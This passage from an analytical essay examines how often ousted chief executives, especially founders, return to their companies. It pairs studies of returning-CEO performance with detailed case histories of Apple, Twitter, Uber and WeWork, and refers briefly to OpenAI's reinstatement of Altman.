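The main study of returning chief executives, or "boomerang CEOs", covers S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2017. The researchers, then at the University of North Carolina, found 167 returns among 6,429 chief executives, according to *OK Boomerang* (Derousseau, 2020). That is 2.6%, or six to seven a year. They also counted executives who went from chief executive to co-chief executive and back, so some of the 167 never fully left the top job.

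MIT Sloan Management Review's *Boomerang CEOs* reports that the annual stock performance of companies under returning chief executives was on average 10.1% lower than that of companies under first-time ones. The gap was wider in fast-changing industries. If the 10.1 is in percentage points and companies under first-time chief executives return 8% a year, $100 invested in them grows to about $126 in three years, while $100 invested in companies under returning chief executives shrinks to about $94.

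Founders made up 44% of the chief executives who returned but only 4% of all chief executives in the sample, and they did even worse than the others who returned. Travis Howell, one of the researchers, repeated this in a 2024 BBC interview quoted in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Boomerang CEOs* (2024). One exception was Panera Bread, a restaurant chain that did very well after its founder, Ron Shaich, returned in 2012.

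The researchers suggest that founders often lack the administrative skills to run a large company, but many founders do it well. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) found that an investor who put equal amounts into large American companies led by their founders from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a benchmark by 8.3% a year. Founders still in charge of a big public company are a select group, since most of those who were bad at it have gone. Founders who return, by contrast, have left at least once, and their companies usually want them back because something has gone wrong.

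Their other explanation is that the company and its market have changed by the time the former chief executive returns. Michael Dell came back to his computer company in 2007 after three years away and carried on much as before, they write, and the shares fell by about 40% before he took the company private. This explanation hardly applies to a founder who returns after a week, because the staff and competitors have not changed much. The 10.1% therefore should not be used to predict how such a company will do.

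Howell also told the BBC that boards bring back former chief executives because they did a great job the first time. Some of that success was probably luck, which tends not to repeat, so a second term will usually be worse than the first. But that would not explain why returning chief executives do worse than other chief executives. That may be because their companies were in worse shape to begin with.

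### Returning to a weak company

Insightia, a company that sells data on corporate governance, makes that argument. It found 35 cases since 2018 in which a company in the Russell 3000, a broader index of American shares, had reappointed a former chief executive. Shareholders made money after 16 of the returns and lost money after 19, as MacLellan (2023), in *Why boomerang CEOs aren’t the worst option, according to new data*, reports. Insightia concluded that returning chief executives don't cause slumps but arrive when the company is already in trouble. (Its owner sponsors the newsletter in which the article appeared.)

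The count of 16 and 19 does little to settle the question, because it doesn't compare the shares with the market. Nineteen of the reappointments came in 2022, when American share prices fell sharply, so many of these shares would probably have fallen under any chief executive. Insightia's figure for the length of the second terms, about a year and a half against an average of seven years for chief executives across the index, is also misleading. In April 2023, 22 of the companies still had their returning chief executive, and anyone who came back in 2022 could have served at most sixteen months by then.

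Other evidence suggests that companies call former chief executives back in bad times. Six companies, including Disney and Starbucks, lost $88 billion in market value in the six months before they announced such a return, according to *Where boomerang CEOs fall short* in Becker's Hospital Review. Half a year later they had regained $10 billion. These were prominent cases, not a random sample, but losses of that size would make almost any new chief executive's record look poor for a while.

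The North Carolina researchers anticipated the objection and compared returning chief executives with others whom companies had hired in a crisis. The returning ones still did worse. This answers only part of the objection, since the researchers also say that companies often rehire a former chief executive because they have failed to prepare a successor and have no one else to turn to. Such a company may have weaknesses that other companies hiring in a crisis don't, and those would lower its share price whoever took the job.

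Earlier studies found much smaller effects. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article quoted in Word Spy's *boomerang CEO*, James Surowiecki mentioned one study in which profitability fell slightly under returning chief executives and another that found no significant difference in long-term performance. Yet the 10.1% figure is the one people cite. Semafor's *Boomerang CEOs are corporate security blankets* (2025) used it when the insurer UnitedHealth brought back Stephen Hemsley, who had retired in 2017. Together, the studies suggest that rehiring a former chief executive seldom rescues a company. It is still unclear how much of the poor performance is the executive's fault.

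### Why the 44% is not a chance of return

Founders seem far more likely than other chief executives to serve twice, but these figures don't give the odds of a return for a founder who has just lost the job. Founders were 44% of the 167 returning chief executives, or about 73 people, and 4% of the 6,429 in the whole sample, or about 257. Dividing 73 by 257 gives 28%, while the same calculation for everyone else gives 94 out of 6,172, or 1.5%.

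But the 28% is not the chance that a removed founder returns, because the 257 include founders who never left and the 73 include founders who left willingly. Michael Dell gave up the job, and Shaich took a two-year break. Boards have good reason to take back a founder who left on friendly terms, still owns a lot of shares and may still be chair, so such a return is weak evidence about founders whom the board forced out.

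Even the 28% depends heavily on who counts as a founder. In the 2009 study of large American companies, 11% of chief executives were founders. If the same share applied here, the sample would contain about 707 founders, and 73 would be only 10% of them. Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the companies and years they cover. The definitions may also differ, and researchers might check founder status more carefully for chief executives who return.

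Estimating the chance that a removed founder returns requires the number of founders whom boards removed, which can be roughly worked out. Gentry and colleagues classified 1,023 of the departures in their data between 2000 and 2018 as dismissals, 870 for poor performance and 153 for personal conduct, or about 54 a year. More recently, Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 168 new chief executives in 2025, and exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* classified about 33% of departures between 2017 and 2025 as forced. Together, these figures imply about 55 forced departures a year.

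At 54 a year, boards would have dismissed about 1,400 chief executives over the 26 years of the North Carolina study. If founders were 4% of them, that makes 56 founders, and if they were 11%, it makes 154. Both numbers may be too high, because boards seldom dismiss founders who hold most of the votes. How many of the 73 returning founders had been removed is unknown, and the chance of return depends almost entirely on it:

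| Returning founders who had been removed (assumed) | Chance of return if boards removed 56 founders | Chance of return if boards removed 154 founders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | 13% |
| 40 | 71% | 26% |

These would be chances of returning at any time, so the chance of a quick reversal must be lower. Insightia found that returning chief executives had been away for an average of two years and four months. Steve Jobs and Jack Dorsey, the best-known founders to come back, were away for much longer. This average may include a few very short absences, but most returns probably happen too late to count as reversals.

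### Databases that miss short absences

Existing databases of departures are badly suited to checking who was in charge a year after each founder's removal. None of the eight categories that Gentry and colleagues use is for a dismissal that the board later reversed. They started with 6,575 possible changes of chief executive and discarded 2,434 as non-events, including cases where the chief executive was still in office. A founder reinstated after a week could easily have been among the discarded cases.

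A later version, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023*, adds more years. The database also has a field meant to show whether someone is serving for the first or second time. This should help trace people who returned after several years, but is less likely to help with absences too short to be recorded as departures.

*Data on departure reasons in US CEO turnover over 1992-2019* covers 3,100 companies but would miss almost every quick reversal, because it records who was chief executive at the start of each year. If a board dismissed a founder in March and took the founder back in June, the same name would appear in both Januaries. If the founder was out from November to February, an interim chief executive would hold the job in January, but the dataset excludes interims who served for less than two years. It also requires at least six consecutive years of data for each company,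 which excludes some of the young companies where disputes with founders are common.

These databases cover public companies, so they would not include OpenAI. The studies of startups cover private companies, but they are designed to explain why founders lose the job and how the company does afterwards. They don't report how many founders got the job back.

Better records of public companies would help only a little. Applying the same 4% and 11% to the 1,023 dismissals gives between 41 and 113 founders over 19 years. If boards reversed 5% of those removals within a year, that would leave between two and six reversals, too few to compare founders who had a funder's support with those who did not. For now, estimating how often removals hold requires collecting individual cases, including some from private companies, and looking at what happened in each.

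## Apple in 1985 and Twitter in 2008: founders who came back years later

Journalists who write about founders returning to their companies usually mention Steve Jobs at Apple and Jack Dorsey at Twitter. Both lost power to a colleague and regained it years later, when the company was in difficulty. Several people involved have described what happened, so both cases are fairly well documented.

### How Jobs lost the Macintosh division

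At the start of 1985 Jobs was Apple's chairman, its largest shareholder and the general manager of the division that made the Macintosh. John Sculley, whom he had recruited from PepsiCo two years earlier, was chief executive. As a division head Jobs reported to Sculley, but he also chaired the board that Sculley reported to. Jobs had never been chief executive, so what happened next was strictly a demotion rather than the removal of a chief executive.

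*Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (Uttal, 1985), which relies mainly on anonymous insiders, reports that the Macintosh division planned to sell 150,000 computers over Christmas 1984 but fell about 50,000 short. The division sold about 19,000 a month early in 1985, and fewer after that. Most of Apple's profit came from an older computer, the Apple II.

Sculley gave his version in a 2011 interview with Greelish (2012, *John Sculley*). Jobs wanted to cut the Macintosh's price, keep advertising it heavily and give the Apple II less attention. Sculley thought Apple couldn't afford both the lower price and the advertising, and warned that he would go to the board if Jobs acted alone. The directors asked Mike Markkula, the vice-chairman and an early investor, to question Apple's executives. After about ten days, Markkula reported that Sculley was right.

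In Uttal's account, the directors pushed for the change. At a meeting on April 11 they urged Sculley to act like a chief executive and decided that Jobs should give up the division, but they set no date. Sculley expected a gradual handover, while Jobs behaved as if he had won a reprieve.

The dispute reached a crisis in May over Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, whom both men wanted as the division's next manager. Gassée asked for a written date for his promotion, which angered Jobs. Jobs then asked his four top aides whether they would choose him over Sculley if they had to. All said yes, without much enthusiasm. On May 23 they encouraged him to fight and proposed winning over the directors one at a time.

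Sculley heard about the plan almost at once and confronted Jobs in front of Apple's senior executives the next morning. The heads of the Apple II division and of sales, two of the most important executives, felt unable to speak up for either man. A few days later Jobs invited Markkula to dinner with his aides, but Markkula told them only that the board would soon reorganize the company. Jobs owned 11.3% of the shares and Markkula 9%, so even together they held far less than a majority. On May 31 Apple announced a new structure in which Jobs had no operating role.

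Jobs remained chairman, with an office in a building he nicknamed Siberia. In July, Sculley told analysts that Jobs would have no part in running Apple "now or in the future" (Gelman, Rogers and colleagues, 1985, *Showdown in Silicon Valley*). Jobs said afterwards that he would have decided differently, but "my vote was just one vote" (Lubenow, 1985, *Jobs Talks About His Rise and Fall*).

On September 12, Jobs told the board he was going to start a company making computers for universities. In his resignation letter, *I am but 30 and want still to contribute and achieve* (1985), he wrote that he had offered to step down as chairman that day. He also wrote that the directors had asked him to wait a week and suggested Apple might invest. The next morning he gave Sculley the names of five employees who were leaving with him: Susan Barnes, a financial controller; the engineers Bud Tribble, George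 Crow and Rich Page; and Dan'l Lewin, who ran marketing to universities. Sculley said the board had expected Jobs to take a few junior people and felt deceived. Jobs resigned on September 17, and the following week Apple sued him and Page.

### Why few people followed him

Some employees would have gone with Jobs. Uttal heard of resignation threats over the summer, and *Steve Jobs vs. Apple* (Wise, 1985) reports that several members of the original Macintosh team were sorry he hadn't taken them. But Jobs's group had decided to leave together and to assure Apple that nobody else would follow, and in late September Gelman and colleagues saw no sign of an exodus.

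Jobs also had little to offer Apple's employees. His new company, NeXT, had six people and no business plan, the computer industry was in a slump, and Apple had just cut a fifth of its workforce. In terms of the staff example above, there was no standing offer, so anyone thinking of leaving would have needed to expect a great many others to leave too. Apple's lawsuit then made joining Jobs riskier. By the time it was settled in January 1986, NeXT employed about ten former Apple employees, and Jobs agreed not to hire any more for six months (Pollack, 1986, *Settlement Gives Apple the Right to Inspect Work of Job's New Firm*).

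The staff were also divided over Jobs. He had called the Apple II marketing team the "dull and boring product division", although the Apple II brought in most of Apple's revenue. Larry Tesler, who worked at Apple at the time, remembered both relief that Jobs was gone and worry about what the company would do without him. Andy Hertzfeld, one of the Macintosh's creators, thought Apple had lost its soul. Mac History's *Showdown at Apple* quotes both men.

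Sculley was already running the company, which also helped the board. When Jobs resigned, William Campbell, the head of sales, said that Apple had managed for four months without him and was "doing just fine" (MacDailyNews, 2011). The shares rose by a dollar to $16.25 the day after the resignation letter. Gelman and colleagues interpreted the rise as investors' judgment of Jobs, but analysts interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Reviews Possible Action Against Jobs* (1985) mostly credited strong summer sales.

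Jobs could still have asked shareholders to elect different directors. Instead he sold his shares, eventually keeping just one.

### The return through NeXT

Apple's board pushed out three chief executives before Jobs took over: Sculley in 1993, his successor Michael Spindler in early 1996 and Gil Amelio in July 1997. Apple's share of the personal computer market fell from 14.1% in 1993 to 6.7% in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Apple's CEO Is Ousted as Steve Jobs' Role Expands*.

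Apple's board did not bring Jobs back the first two times it replaced its chief executive. Sculley has said that he should have suggested Jobs's return in 1993, but the board had him looking for a buyer for Apple. About two years later, Jobs visited Amelio, a new Apple director who was then running a chip company, and asked for help becoming chief executive. Amelio writes in *On the Firing Line Excerpt* that Jobs could not explain what he would do with the company, and says he declined to support him. Amelio wrote this after losing his own job at Apple, and he had reason to make Jobs look unprepared. Meanwhile, the board was again trying to sell the company. When that failed, it dismissed Spindler and appointed Amelio without a search.

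Jobs returned because Apple needed an operating system. The new one it was developing was years late, and by the autumn of 1996 Apple was looking for one to buy or license. The likely choice was a startup called Be. *Something's Rotten in Cupertino* (Schlender, 1997) describes how Jobs telephoned Apple's chief technologist in November to argue against Be, and by early December was offering NeXT instead. On December 20 Apple agreed to buy NeXT for $377.5 million in cash and 1.5 million shares. NeXT had made a profit in only one year and had sold about 50,000 computers before it stopped making them, but it had an operating system that Apple could use.

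Amelio made Jobs an adviser but did not give him a board seat. By February 1997 two NeXT executives were running Apple's software and hardware engineering. Schlender suspected that Jobs might be planning a takeover, because Jobs's friend Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, was offering to raise the money. But Schlender thought Apple's passive board was unlikely to ask Jobs to replace Amelio.

It did so four months later, largely because of Edgar Woolard, a former head of the chemical company DuPont who had joined the board in June 1996. Woolard put Apple's chance of recovery at 10 to 20% under Amelio and at 60% if Jobs came back, according to the *Wall Street Journal* obituary quoted in MacDailyNews' *Edgar S. Woolard Jr., who brought Steve Jobs back to Apple, dead* (2023). While in London for Wimbledon, he called the other directors, told Amelio he had to go, and then called Jobs, who agreed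 only to be an adviser.

The Hermiston Herald's *Comparing the sudden firings of Sam Altman and Steve Jobs* (2023) instead says Jobs talked the board into firing Amelio. Woolard's account is first-hand, and Fred Anderson, then Apple's finance chief, also called Woolard the catalyst. Jobs may well have encouraged the decision, but he had no vote on it.

Jobs soon had more influence than the directors. He threatened to leave unless all of them except Woolard resigned, as Business Insider recounts, and nearly all of them did. Their replacements included Ellison and Campbell, who had said in 1985 that Apple was fine without Jobs (Bocconi University). In September 1997 the new board made Jobs interim chief executive. Apple (1997) announced that the board was still looking for a permanent chief executive and expected to find one by the end of the year. Jobs stayed in the role and dropped "interim"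 from his title in 2000.

### Jack Dorsey at Twitter

Unlike Jobs, Dorsey lost the top job. He was Twitter's first chief executive, and by 2008 the site kept crashing and the company's bills for text messages were growing. According to the journalist Nick Bilton's book *Hatching Twitter*, in a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2013), the board gave Dorsey three months to fix the problems, but before the time was up, two directors from Twitter's venture capital investors took him to breakfast and told him that Evan Williams, another co-founder, was replacing him.

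Dorsey kept a seat on the board, but without a vote. Bilton describes the seat as still a source of power, according to Newton (2013) in *'Hatching Twitter' review*. In 2010 the board replaced Williams as chief executive with Dick Costolo, the chief operating officer. Bilton's *Turmoil at Twitter* (2013) reports that Costolo and the directors were already discussing Dorsey's return on the day Williams lost the job. Williams never got it back, so Twitter had two founder removals that held.

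Dorsey returned in 2011 as executive chairman, in charge of the product, while also running Square, the payments company he had co-founded. Costolo remained chief executive until the summer of 2015, when Dorsey took over temporarily. The board made the appointment permanent that October. Fortune (2016) notes that Dorsey had reportedly insisted on being allowed to change the board first, much as Jobs had at Apple.

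Dorsey's second term went badly at first. By January 2016 Twitter's shares had fallen by nearly half since his return, to below their IPO price (Fortune, 2016). That autumn the company was considering a sale, and Chris Sacca, an early investor, said he had lost patience with Dorsey (Fortune, 2016).

Early in 2020 the investment firm Elliott Management said it would nominate four directors for three seats. It wanted Dorsey to run Twitter full-time or leave, according to Vanity Fair. Twitter had only one class of shares, so he could not rely on extra votes to defeat the challenge. The company gave up three board seats within days, and Dorsey kept his job with a target of increasing users by at least 20% that year. He left in November 2021, saying it was his own decision. Elliott had wanted him out less than two years earlier, so the resignation may have been forced, but there is no clear evidence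 that it was.

### How a delayed return happens

At both companies, a successor took over and the founder could not return for years. The chance to return came only when a later chief executive was doing badly enough for the board to look for someone else.

Even then the founder was only one candidate. Apple's board filled the top job three times between 1993 and 1997 and chose Jobs once. Twitter's board filled it in 2010 and 2015 and chose Dorsey the second time. Founders therefore filled two of the five vacancies, at companies picked for this comparison because their founders came back. The share must be a good deal lower among all companies that have pushed out a founder.

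For a return to happen, the founder also has to be available and the company has to be independent. Apple tried to sell itself in 1993, 1995 and 1996, and if IBM or Sun had bought it, Jobs would probably never have run it. Ellison told Schlender that he and Jobs had almost made an offer for Apple, but that Jobs backed out because he was enjoying his work at Pixar, his film company. Someone who predicted in 1985 that Jobs would return would have been right, but mostly by luck. Jobs himself said at the time that he had once hoped to come and go at Apple, but that this was no longer going to happen.

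A connection to the company helps a founder return. Dorsey had his board seat, while Jobs had no such connection until Apple bought NeXT. Both then had strong bargaining positions because the boards needed them more than they needed the jobs. This fits Hart and Moore's bargaining model. In 1985 Apple's directors thought the company would do at least as well under Sculley, so Jobs had nothing to bargain with. By 1997 Woolard thought Apple's chances were three to six times better with Jobs than with Amelio.

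### Why the comparison with Altman misleads

Apple's directors turned to Jobs in 1997 because they had come to want him back, not to undo the decision of 1985. Most of them had not been on the board then, the company's problems were different, and they were offering him a job he had never held. OpenAI's board, by contrast, could not maintain its decision to remove Altman. It took him back after five days, before any successor had had time to fail, under pressure that included a letter from nearly all the staff.

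One can judge whether a founder is likely to return within a week by what employees, funders and the remaining directors are doing. The chance of a return ten years later depends mainly on how the successors perform, which nobody can know on the day of the removal.

The part of Jobs's story that does resemble Altman's is the spring of 1985, when Jobs was trying to stop the board from taking his job away. Nearly everything was against him. Sculley was in place, anyone could check the poor sales figures, and the second-largest block of shares belonged to Markkula, who did not take his side. The staff had no other employer ready to take them. Dorsey's position in 2008 was similar, with a co-founder ready to take over, an unreliable website and investors' representatives delivering the news. By the conditions set out earlier, both decisions should have held, and both did. (Two cases that everyone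 already knows about are not much of a test.)

Lichtenberg and Ivanova quote the journalist Ashlee Vance, who said at the time that dismissing Altman was like Apple firing Jobs after the iPhone had become a bestseller. Jobs lost his division during a slump in its sales, whereas OpenAI was growing extremely fast when Altman was dismissed, so Altman's supporters had a much better record to point to.

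The comparison with Jobs can also make founders too hopeful. In 2017, Travis Kalanick, who had just lost the top job at Uber, was talking of "Steve Jobs-ing" his way back, according to Business Insider's *This is why Steve Jobs got fired from Apple* (2017). Jobs's own return took twelve years and came when Apple was running out of money.

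## Uber in 2017 and WeWork in 2019: removals that held against founders with voting control

Jobs in 1985 and Dorsey in 2008 had little formal power to resist removal. Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, had more, because he could fill three seats on its board. Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had enough votes to replace his entire board. Kalanick and Neumann still lost their jobs as chief executive and never got them back.

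### The investors' letter to Kalanick

Uber had a series of scandals in the first half of 2017. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote that her manager had sexually harassed her and that the personnel department had dismissed her complaints. The same month Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car division, sued Uber, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. In March the New York Times reported that Uber had used software to hide its cars from officials trying to enforce local laws. In June reporters revealed that an executive had obtained the medical records of a passenger raped by an Uber driver in India.

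All of this appears in Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), the fullest account of Kalanick's resignation. The complaint gives only one side, because Benchmark, a venture capital firm and one of Uber's largest shareholders, was suing Kalanick.

On June 13 Uber published the recommendations of a law firm it had hired to investigate. The first was to "review and reallocate the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick". Kalanick announced a leave of absence and promised to come back as "Travis 2.0", according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Employees Are Circulating A Petition To Reinstate Travis Kalanick*. A week later, five investors wrote to him demanding that he resign. According to Florian (2019), *One Bright Spot in the WeWork Debacle*, they threatened to make the letter public if he refused. He resigned that evening.

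The investors behind the letter held about 40% of the votes, and even a majority of shareholders ordinarily can't dismiss a chief executive. Kalanick himself had only about 16% of the votes, so "voting control" is a loose description of his position. His power came mainly from his ability to fill board seats. In June 2016 the shareholders had increased the number of voting directors from eight to eleven and let him choose all three new ones. The holders of a majority of Class B stock chose another four. Benchmark alleges that Kalanick and his allies held that majority at the time, which would have let him fill seven of the eleven seats, not counting his own, as long as his allies stayed with him.

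A shortage of money doesn't explain why Kalanick gave in so quickly. Uber had about $7 billion in cash that spring and was losing roughly $700 million a quarter, so its cash would have lasted more than two years. Benchmark's complaint never mentions a need for funds.

Kalanick faced a public fight if he refused to resign. Benchmark says that, because of promises he made when he resigned, it held off suing him for fraud and joining other large shareholders in a public attempt to remove him. Kalanick told the New York Times he had accepted the investors' request so that Uber would not "be distracted with another fight". Uber's losses were so large that it would eventually have to raise money again, and a quarrel with its main investors would have made that harder. But in June 2017 that need was still some way off.

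### The staff petition

Within days, more than 1,100 employees had used their Uber accounts to sign an online letter asking the board to bring Kalanick back. Uber had about 15,000 employees, according to Techamper's *Some Uber employees are circulating a petition to get Travis Kalanick reinstated* (2017), so about 7% signed.

The Next Web's *What culture problem?* (2017) printed the letter. The signers admitted that Kalanick was flawed but thought Uber could not succeed without him, and they accused the investors and directors of acting out of self-interest. They wanted him back "in an operational role", which could have meant a job below chief executive. They did not threaten to resign or take any other action if the board refused.

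The 7% probably understates his support, because the organizers collected the names in less than twelve hours, before most employees had seen the letter. Even so, more signatures would have put little pressure on the directors unless they expected employees to leave. No other company had offered to hire Uber's staff. In the invented example above, a walkout without such an offer needed 70% of the staff to start.

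TechSpot reported that a separate petition called on employees to "revolt" by contacting current and former directors to say that the board had made a mistake. Some colleagues disagreed strongly, and one told BuzzFeed News that the petition was "ridiculous" because Kalanick had known about the cultural problems and ignored them.

The petition to bring Kalanick back was unusually easy for the board to turn down. The complaints against him were specific, and an outside law firm had spent more than three months investigating the company's culture. The investors who might have backed his return were the ones who had demanded his resignation. But Uber had no successor ready, and a committee of 14 executives ran the company over the summer. Although this should have made a reversal more likely by the reasoning set out earlier, Kalanick did not return as chief executive.

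### How Kalanick lost his remaining influence

Kalanick kept trying to regain influence. Around June 22 he gave up the board seat reserved for the chief executive and appointed himself to one of the three he controlled. In his resignation letter he had promised to fill the other two with independent people approved by all but one of the directors, and to write this into the shareholders' voting agreement. When the amended agreement arrived, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

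Benchmark sued Kalanick on August 10 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, asking the judge to abolish the three board seats. It argued that he had obtained its consent to the seats in 2016 by hiding misconduct, and that he now meant to fill the board with allies who would make him chief executive again. It also cited press reports that candidates for the job had withdrawn because he was still involved in the search.

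Kalanick's lawyers replied that he had turned Benchmark's $12 million investment into more than $7 billion (Fortune, 2017). They also argued that the dispute belonged in arbitration, and at the end of August the judge put the case on hold so an arbitrator could hear it. No court decided whether Kalanick had obtained the seats by fraud.

By then the directors had chosen a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who ran the travel company Expedia. On September 29 Kalanick filled the two empty board seats he controlled with Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and John Thain, a former head of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. He did not warn the other directors, who were about to vote on proposals to reduce his power.

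Those proposals were tied to an investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. As Florian notes, the deal gave every share one vote. It also enlarged the board to 17 seats, which reduced Kalanick's three seats from 27% of the board to 18%. The directors, including Kalanick, approved the changes unanimously in October. SoftBank and its partners completed the purchase in January 2018, and Benchmark dropped its lawsuit.

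Outside money therefore helped end Kalanick's formal power, but several months after he had lost the job. Uber received about $1.25 billion and didn't need the rest, which went to shareholders who wanted to sell. Kalanick was one of them, and the chance to sell about $1.4 billion of shares gave him a good financial reason to vote for a deal that weakened him.

Uber went public in May 2019. Kalanick sold nearly all of his remaining shares late that year and left the board on December 31, two and a half years after resigning as chief executive.

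### What Neumann's votes allowed

WeWork took long leases on buildings and rented out the space for shorter periods. SoftBank invested in January 2019 at a valuation of $47 billion. In August, WeWork's parent, The We Company, filed to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, Neumann would be able to decide any shareholder vote, including the election of directors (Fortune, 2019).

Neumann had about 113.5 million shares with 20 votes each, according to CTech's *WeWork’s Prospectus*. SoftBank had paid $10.6 billion for slightly more shares, 113.9 million, but they carried one vote each, so it had about one-twentieth of Neumann's votes.

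After investors objected, WeWork cut Neumann's extra votes from 20 to 10 per share. It also said the board could remove him and choose his successor, according to Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019). Under the earlier plan, his wife and two directors would have chosen the successor if he died or became incapacitated (CNN, 2019). These concessions changed little, because the board of a Delaware company can normally dismiss its chief executive anyway. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist whom Florian interviewed, said the directors could vote to fire Neumann, but he could then replace them.

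The table shows how much voting power he lost with each concession, assuming he owned 22% of the shares and nobody else had extra votes. Press reports put his holding at between a fifth and a quarter.

| Votes per share | When they applied | Neumann's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Plan of August 2019 | 85% |
| 10 | Amended plan of September 13 | 74% |
| 3 | Terms of his resignation on September 24 | 46% |
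| 1 | If he had no extra votes | 22% |

Only the last concession cost him his majority, and he made it when he gave up the job.

### Why Neumann stepped down all the same

By mid-September investors were willing to value WeWork at no more than $15 billion, and some estimates fell to $10 billion. On September 16 the company postponed the share sale. It lost both the money from the sale and a loan of up to $6 billion, which its banks had agreed to make only if the sale raised at least $3 billion.

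WeWork could not last long without that money. Breakingviews calculated in *WeWork founder's strong hand gets rapidly weaker* (2019) that the company's $2.5 billion in cash would run out by the middle of 2020 if it kept spending at the previous year's rate. But its spending had risen. WeWork raised $3.4 billion in the first half of 2019, yet its cash grew by only $845 million, according to Sherman (2019) in *3 Ways WeWork Board Members Can Pressure CEO Adam Neumann*. It must have used about $2.6 billion in six months, and at that rate the cash would be gone by the end of the year.

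Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, wanted Neumann out, and Neumann had nobody else to ask for billions of dollars. Breakingviews noted that Neumann could call a shareholder vote and dismiss SoftBank's board representative. But that would have antagonized WeWork's main source of funding when the company had little cash.

Neumann had also personally borrowed about $380 million by the end of July, from a $500 million credit line with three banks. *WeWork Board Members Want to Kick Founder Adam Neumann Out* (Tan, McBride and Davis, 2019) reported that the banks wanted to revise the terms because the failed share sale had cast doubt on the value of his collateral. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld suggested to Sherman that Neumann's opponents could get the banks to demand repayment. It isn't clear that anyone did this before he resigned, but a founder who has borrowed against his shares can't easily let the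 company fail out of defiance.

On September 24 the board voted to remove Neumann as chief executive. *WeWork's Neumann voted to oust himself as CEO after failed IPO* (Franklin, Sen and Koh, 2019) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that he voted for his own removal and put up little resistance. He stayed on as non-executive chairman. Two other executives took over jointly, so WeWork, like Uber, had no permanent successor ready.

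### SoftBank's rescue

By early October WeWork was forecasting that it would soon run out of money. JPMorgan was trying to arrange loans, and on October 11 SoftBank made a rival offer. The board gave the decision to a committee of two directors, Bruce Dunlevie of Benchmark and Lewis Frankfort, a former head of the handbag company Coach.

They gave their version in The We Company's *Verified Complaint*, which they filed against SoftBank the following April. SoftBank had already promised to invest $1.5 billion in 2020. According to the complaint, SoftBank's chief operating officer, Marcelo Claure, told Dunlevie that SoftBank would withhold this money if WeWork borrowed elsewhere. JPMorgan's loans, the only alternative, depended on the same $1.5 billion, so the threat made them much harder to arrange. SoftBank was also offering about $2.5 billion more than JPMorgan. The committee accepted SoftBank's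 offer, and all sides signed on October 22.

The terms show how weak WeWork's position was. SoftBank had agreed in January to pay $110 a share for its $1.5 billion investment. WeWork announced that SoftBank would now pay $11.60, so the same money would buy about 129 million shares instead of 14 million. SoftBank also offered $5.05 billion in debt financing and up to $3 billion to buy shares from other investors and employees.

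In return, SoftBank got the right to name five of the ten directors and the executive chairman. Neumann left the board and gave the directors the votes attached to his founder shares. WeWork reported that these changes took effect on October 30, the day SoftBank paid the $1.5 billion.

Neumann had given up his voting control, but SoftBank and the committee disagreed about whether SoftBank now controlled the company. According to The Fast Mode, SoftBank said it did not, because it would not have a majority at any shareholder or board meeting. The committee argued that two further directors had close ties to SoftBank and that, counting Neumann's shares, SoftBank controlled 66.4% of the votes.

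### What Neumann received

The press put Neumann's exit package at $1.6 to $1.7 billion. The Jerusalem Post's *WeWork Israeli founder Adam Neumann to receive $1.7 billion payoff* lists its three main parts: the right to sell $970 million of shares, a $185 million consulting fee and a $500 million loan to repay his credit line.

The total is misleading because Neumann had to repay the loan and give up shares to get the $970 million. The consulting fee was the only outright payment. But SoftBank offered him $19.19 a share when it was paying $11.60 for new ones. At $11.60, his shares would have brought about $586 million, so the offer was worth about $384 million more. That premium and the fee together come to roughly $570 million, about a third of the reported total. He also got better terms on another class of shares, which could bring him hundreds of millions of dollars if WeWork later went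 public, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

WeWork's employees were furious and unlikely to revolt in Neumann's favor. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was preparing to lay off thousands of them, and that most of those selling shares to SoftBank would get less than they had thought the shares were worth.

In April 2020 SoftBank cancelled the share purchase, saying WeWork had not met some of the conditions. Neumann had already surrendered his votes, so he could no longer put pressure on SoftBank through the board. He and the committee sued instead. The head of Delaware's Court of Chancery let the committee's claim for breach of contract go ahead but dismissed its claim that SoftBank had breached its duties to the other shareholders (Bouchard, 2020, *In re WeWork Litigation*).

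The parties settled in February 2021, shortly before the trial. SoftBank (2021) kept the terms confidential, but the Los Angeles Times' *SoftBank settles WeWork lawsuit, leaving embattled co-founder with windfall* (2021) reported them, citing people familiar with the agreement. Neumann would sell about $480 million of stock, roughly half the original amount. He would also get $50 million for legal fees, $50 million of a fee he had already been promised, and five more years to repay a loan of about $430 million. The Real Deal (2021) later cited a report that he had received an additional stock award worth about $245 million, which other early shareholders had not been offered.

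### The attempt to buy WeWork back

WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. Neumann said the company had failed to take advantage of a product that was more relevant than ever (Pringle, 2023, *WeWork’s ousted founder Adam Neumann fires subtle shots at his successors*). Early in 2024 his lawyers complained that WeWork would not give him the information he needed to make an offer. In March he bid more than $500 million for the company.

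Travis Howell, who had studied returning chief executives, said Neumann's return would make him nervous because Neumann's original vision had "led to some disasters" (W. P. Carey School of Business).

Neumann's earlier voting control didn't help him here, because lenders have first claim on a company in bankruptcy. WeWork's lenders preferred a plan in which Yardi, a property software company, put in new money and took a majority of the shares, leaving the lenders with a minority. Neumann dropped his bid in late May. The court approved the lenders' plan on May 30, and it took effect on June 11, according to WeWork. Neumann continued to run Flow, a housing company he had started after leaving WeWork.

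Had the bid succeeded and put him back in charge, it would have been a delayed return.

### Whether the founders were beaten or bought out

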